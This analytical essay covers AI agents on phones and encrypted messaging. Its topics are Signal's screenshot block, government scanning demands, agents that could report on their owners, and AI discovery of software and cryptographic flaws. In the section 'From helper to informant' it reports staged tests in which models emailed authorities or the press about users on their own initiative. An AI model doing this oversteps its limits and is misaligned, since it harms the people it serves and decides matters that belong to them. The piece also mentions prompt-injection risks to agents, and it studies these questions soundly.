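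CyberInsider describes one case that supports her. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for the open-source agent Clawdbot that anyone on the internet could reach. Through one of them, a stranger could have linked a new device to the owner's Signal account and read the messages. The case shows how dangerous it is to collect so much access in one place. But the owner had connected that agent to Signal and set it up badly, so the case is weaker evidence about agents that Apple or Google build into a phone.

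A commenter on the Slashdot story replied that modern operating systems keep apps apart, so an agent should see nothing from Signal unless Signal shares it. That doesn't account for agents that read the screen. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that Google and Apple have both released screen-reading features over the past year. In November 2026 Signal responded by blocking screenshots by default on iPhones and Android phones, so that Gemini and Siri can't capture its chats.

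The block also stops people from taking their own screenshots unless they turn it off. When Signal introduced a similar block on Windows, it acknowledged that some screen readers for visually impaired people might not work properly. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) adds that Signal lacks strong tools for the job, especially on Macs, and has asked Google, Apple and Microsoft for better ones. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) points out that Alice's assistant can still read what Bob writes if she uses a Mac or has turned the block off.

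Green and Whittaker agree about prompt injection but differ over an agent that only reads. Green finds the case for private inference "compelling" for such an agent, while Whittaker told Fortune that an agent's access to Signal messages is itself a way in for attackers. Green has the better argument if the agent can't send anything, because an attacker who fooled it would have no easy way to get the data out. But Whittaker's warning applies better to the actual products, since companies are building agents to act. Her claim that encryption no longer matters still goes too far, because the company relaying a message can't read it in transit, even if there is an agent on the phone.

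Signal wants operating systems to let apps keep agents out. That wouldn't help with an agent the user has chosen to let in. Green says no cryptographic tool can stop such an agent from uploading facts to a search company if its designer told it to, so any protection would have to come from law, politics and corporate incentives.

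## Government demands and the future of encrypted messaging

A government might want to question Bob's agent too. Green raised this possibility in January 2025, when the EU and Britain were debating message scanning, which automatically checks private messages or files for illegal content. He had come to think that scanning and AI assistants were "going to end up in the same place."

He returned to the subject in June 2026. Put together, his reasoning has four premises:

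1. Governments want to find new abuse images, grooming and hate speech, which takes AI that can understand private data.
2. Such systems are hard to build securely, and technology companies have resisted building them.
3. The same companies are now choosing to build general-purpose agents that could do this work.
4. Police could save a lot of time and money by putting questions to an agent that has already read everything.

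In Green's view, the only remaining question is who may talk to the agent. He imagines the police asking it whether a user has written hate speech in private notes or might be cheating on taxes. Officials could even call this good for privacy, since no officer would search through anyone's papers and the police would learn only about people who had probably broken the law.

The prediction that companies would build the capability themselves has held up well, as Gemini and Siri AI show. But agents that can answer such questions don't yet answer them for the police. Someone would have to build that connection, either because a law requires it or because a company decides to.

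### Known images and new ones

The oldest kind of scanning looks for images that investigators have already identified. Software computes a short fingerprint of each photo, designed to stay the same if somebody resizes or compresses the file, and compares it with a list of known fingerprints. It doesn't need to identify what the photo shows. The main danger is that someone could add other material to the list, and users can't check the list because it contains only fingerprints.

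New material is much harder to detect, because software has to interpret the content. A photo of a child in the bath may be evidence of abuse or a picture for the grandparents. A message asking a girl whether her parents are home may come from a predator or from her aunt. Green points out that detecting grooming in calls would require transcribing them and then interpreting the conversation without false alarms. Even a model that flagged only one in 100,000 innocent messages would raise 10,000 false alarms per billion.

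Governments still have a serious case. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, accepts that encryption can keep the police from information they legitimately need. Abuse images keep harming the children in them as long as people share them, and a child who is being groomed often won't tell anybody. Governments also want to detect new material because matching known images doesn't help a child whose abuse nobody has discovered. Green himself asks whether anyone could blame governments for wanting access to an agent that might help.

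### What Europe and Britain have demanded

In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming. The European Parliament's position, adopted in November 2023, exempted end-to-end encrypted messages from these orders. EU governments did not agree on their own position until November 2025. Their version dropped compulsory scanning, let companies continue scanning voluntarily and asked the Commission to reconsider compulsory scanning later. Both were negotiating positions, but they were far from the mandatory system that had worried Green.

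Britain has gone further in law. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Ministers said at the time that Ofcom could give such an order only where it was technically feasible. Green wrote in June 2026 that Ofcom's published rules more or less require encrypted messengers to detect crime. That seems too strong, because Ofcom's first codes of practice, from December 2024, left private messages out of their scanning measures. His argument applies better to Ofcom's unused power to order scanning, since a capable agent on every phone would make it harder to say that scanning isn't feasible.

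Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can also issue a Technical Capability Notice, which forces a company to change how its systems work without telling its users. In January 2025 it used one to demand access to iCloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for stored data. In response, Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February. In *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* (2025), Green stressed that the law doesn't clearly limit such demands to people in Britain, and that a company obeying one would have to lie to its customers.

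The American director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had dropped the demand. The Financial Times then reported that the government had issued a new one in September, this time covering only British users. In June 2026 Green described Apple as still battling Britain.

These orders concerned stored data, which police would still have to search. An order covering an agent could give police access to a system that had already processed the user's data.

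### Apple's photo-scanning plan

Green expects the pressure to work differently in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by a private company acting on its own. Apple or Google could therefore set up its agents to report crimes to the company, which would pass the serious ones to the police.

Apple announced a similar system in 2021, in which iPhones would check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. After about thirty matches, Apple's staff could look at the matching photos and report the user. Technical experts quickly found flaws in the design. Apple paused the plan and abandoned it in 2022.

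Monteiro makes a strong case that the objections to Apple's plan went beyond security. Even an error-free, unhackable scanner would make a person's phone inspect its owner on somebody else's behalf. An agent that reports its owner would inspect far more of the owner's life, whereas Apple's plan at least searched only for items on a fixed list.

The legal gap is a little narrower than Green's short account suggests. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, but it doesn't require them to search for it. If officials ordered or closely directed a search, a court could treat the company as acting for the government, and the Fourth Amendment would apply. The episode shows that public criticism can stop a very large company when no law does.

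### From helper to informant

Green says the difference between a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy "comes down mainly to a matter of prompting", with perhaps some extra training of the model. Experiments partly support this claim.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press in simulated tests, when researchers gave it evidence of serious misconduct, tools such as email, and an instruction to act boldly or take initiative. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) later tested models from several companies in staged cases of misconduct. Models reported people to outsiders substantially more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

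None of these models was ordered to inform on anyone, so a direct order would presumably have a larger effect. But the rates also varied widely between model families under similar instructions, which means that training matters too. The misconduct was staged, so the tests don't show whether a model would be right about a real person's taxes after reading years of jokes and half-finished plans, which matters more to the person it accuses.

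An agent that reports on its user also needs somewhere to send its reports and somebody to act on them. Green's claim is most convincing as a point about how little work it would take to set up such reporting. In 2021 Apple had to design an entire scanning system, whereas a company with an agent already in place could write a paragraph of instructions and add an address for the reports.

### Whether technical choices still matter

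In January 2025 Green wrote that "it doesn't really matter what technical choices we make around privacy" once a capable agent is on the phone. Even if the agent ran on the device or on trusted hardware, he argued, the government could still demand to question it.

Suppose Britain secretly ordered Apple to make Siri report suspicious messages. If Apple changed its cloud software, it would have to add the new version to the public log, and researchers could later examine it. If Apple changed the phone's software, researchers could take the update apart. A version only for Britain would be no easier to hide. Green made this point about iCloud in February 2025, arguing that a separate British version would amount to an admission and that reverse-engineers would start asking questions.

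So the design helps against a secret order that affects everyone. It helps less against an order that concerns one suspect, because a log of server software doesn't necessarily record the text each phone sends with a request. Adding a few sentences to that text might be enough to change what an agent looks for. The design doesn't help at all against an open law, because Apple could log the change publicly and Siri would still report its users.

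Technical choices can also affect which laws pass. Green wrote that nearly all attempts to restrict encryption over the previous decade had failed, mostly because so many people already used it. He thinks a government can get rid of a feature that 1 or 2% of customers have turned on, but that this becomes harder at 25% and impossible at 50%. He blamed Apple for waiting until the end of 2022 to offer encrypted backups, though it had the technology in 2016, and for then barely advertising them. Google had provided encrypted backups since 2018.

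What companies build and turn on by default changes what politicians dare to demand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical choices don't matter. The same would apply to agents. A government would find it harder to take away agents that answered only to their users once a billion people were used to them. But if the first popular agents reported to their makers, people might get used to that instead.

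### The prediction that police will "go dark"

In August 2026, after a few days at a security conference in Baltimore, Green gave another reason to expect government pressure. He worried that AI would make software too secure.

The FBI began warning in 2014 that encryption was making it "go dark", meaning that it could no longer read communications it had a right to read. In 2016 it tried to force Apple to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the dispute ended when an outside company hacked the phone. Green thinks this set the pattern for the next decade. Governments kept asking for exceptional access, a deliberately built way for them to read encrypted data, but with less urgency because they could buy hacking tools such as GrayKey, which unlocks phones that the police have seized, and NSO Group's Pegasus, which breaks into phones remotely.

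Those tools depend on software flaws, which AI now finds in enormous numbers. Green expects that "over the next two years" major software will probably run out of flaws that attackers can exploit remotely. He thinks some bugs will remain, but useful ones will become scarce in well-maintained products. The police would then lose much of what they can do now, and governments would again press companies to build a way in. He fears that the United States would mostly weaken its own systems and give foreign spies new ways to attack them, while other countries might stop using American software.

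Asked by himself what to do about it, he answers, "I honestly have no idea."

There is plenty of evidence that AI is good at finding the flaws. In May 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks of Anthropic launching its Mythos model for security work. Other companies can do it too. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

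Fixing the flaws is going less well. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt quotes a Microsoft manager describing "a mad dash" to keep up with Mythos, which found 90 critical bugs in the company's SharePoint collaboration software in April alone. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at several large organizations that suggested hurried repairs were breaking things.

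In Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, security experts Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos predicted that attackers would benefit over the same two years. Stamos had written an opinion piece with Green about Apple and Britain the year before. Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, reported in August that securing networks would be "rocky" for several years.

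Either side could be right, since a flood of discoveries could mean that companies are clearing out decades of old bugs or that the supply is nowhere near running out. Programmers are using AI to write new code quickly, which introduces new bugs. The phone operating systems that police tools attack change more slowly than most apps, which favors Green. A steady fall in serious new flaws in iOS and Android would be much better evidence for him than the total number of bugs.

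Even if Green is right about remote attacks, the police would still have other ways to get data. GrayKey works on phones they physically have, which his forecast doesn't cover. As recently as October 2026, 404 Media reported that GrayKey's maker was exploiting an iOS flaw to get around a feature that locks down iPhones left unused for 72 hours. Apple also holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can hand them over. Two years seems too soon to me for the shortage Green describes, but his account of how governments would respond to one is convincing. They would start looking for another way in just as agents that had read everything were becoming common.

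### If AI breaks the ciphers

AI might also defeat the encryption itself. In July, Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, assessed two attacks. One roughly halved the bits of security in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Its designers then withdrew it, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. The other attack slightly improved an impractical attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher. Green worried more about public-key encryption than about ciphers like AES.

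By October, Green had become more pessimistic about both. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) disagreed because he trusts cryptographers' habit of over-engineering.

In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two new American encryption standards. Outside cryptographers writing in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found no practical break. The attack needs vastly more computation against the standards themselves than older attacks that are already infeasible. The cryptographers advised continuing the move to these standards.

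In December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed new, still unpublished weaknesses in current encryption, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Parekh (2026), *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*. Government agencies said they saw no immediate, widespread threat.

### Law, politics and corporate incentives

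Better ciphers wouldn't stop an agent from reporting its owner. Green thinks any protection against governments also has to come from law, politics and corporate incentives. In 2025 he said he hoped society would make the right political choice about who may question agents, but he wasn't confident that it would.

Corporate incentives have helped protect encryption so far. Apple gave up a feature in Britain rather than secretly weaken it, and WhatsApp and Signal have plausibly threatened to leave the country. But Britain has only about 68 million people, and Green doubts that Apple could persuade its shareholders to risk its business in China, where it also makes many of its phones, over something as abstract as trust. If Apple gave in to Britain, he sees no reason why China wouldn't ask for the same thing.

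In February 2025 Green and Stamos proposed in the Wall Street Journal that the United States forbid American companies to install encryption backdoors at the request of foreign governments. Apple would then have to break American law to obey a secret British order. Green calls this "a good bind", because Apple could no longer comply quietly, even if its shareholders preferred that.

The rule would suit the iCloud dispute well, but it wouldn't cover a demand from Washington or a company that chose on its own to have its agents report crimes. It might not even cover a foreign order to change an agent's instructions, because Siri could report Bob without anyone changing the encryption. A law for agents would have to specify who may give them instructions and who may receive what they find.
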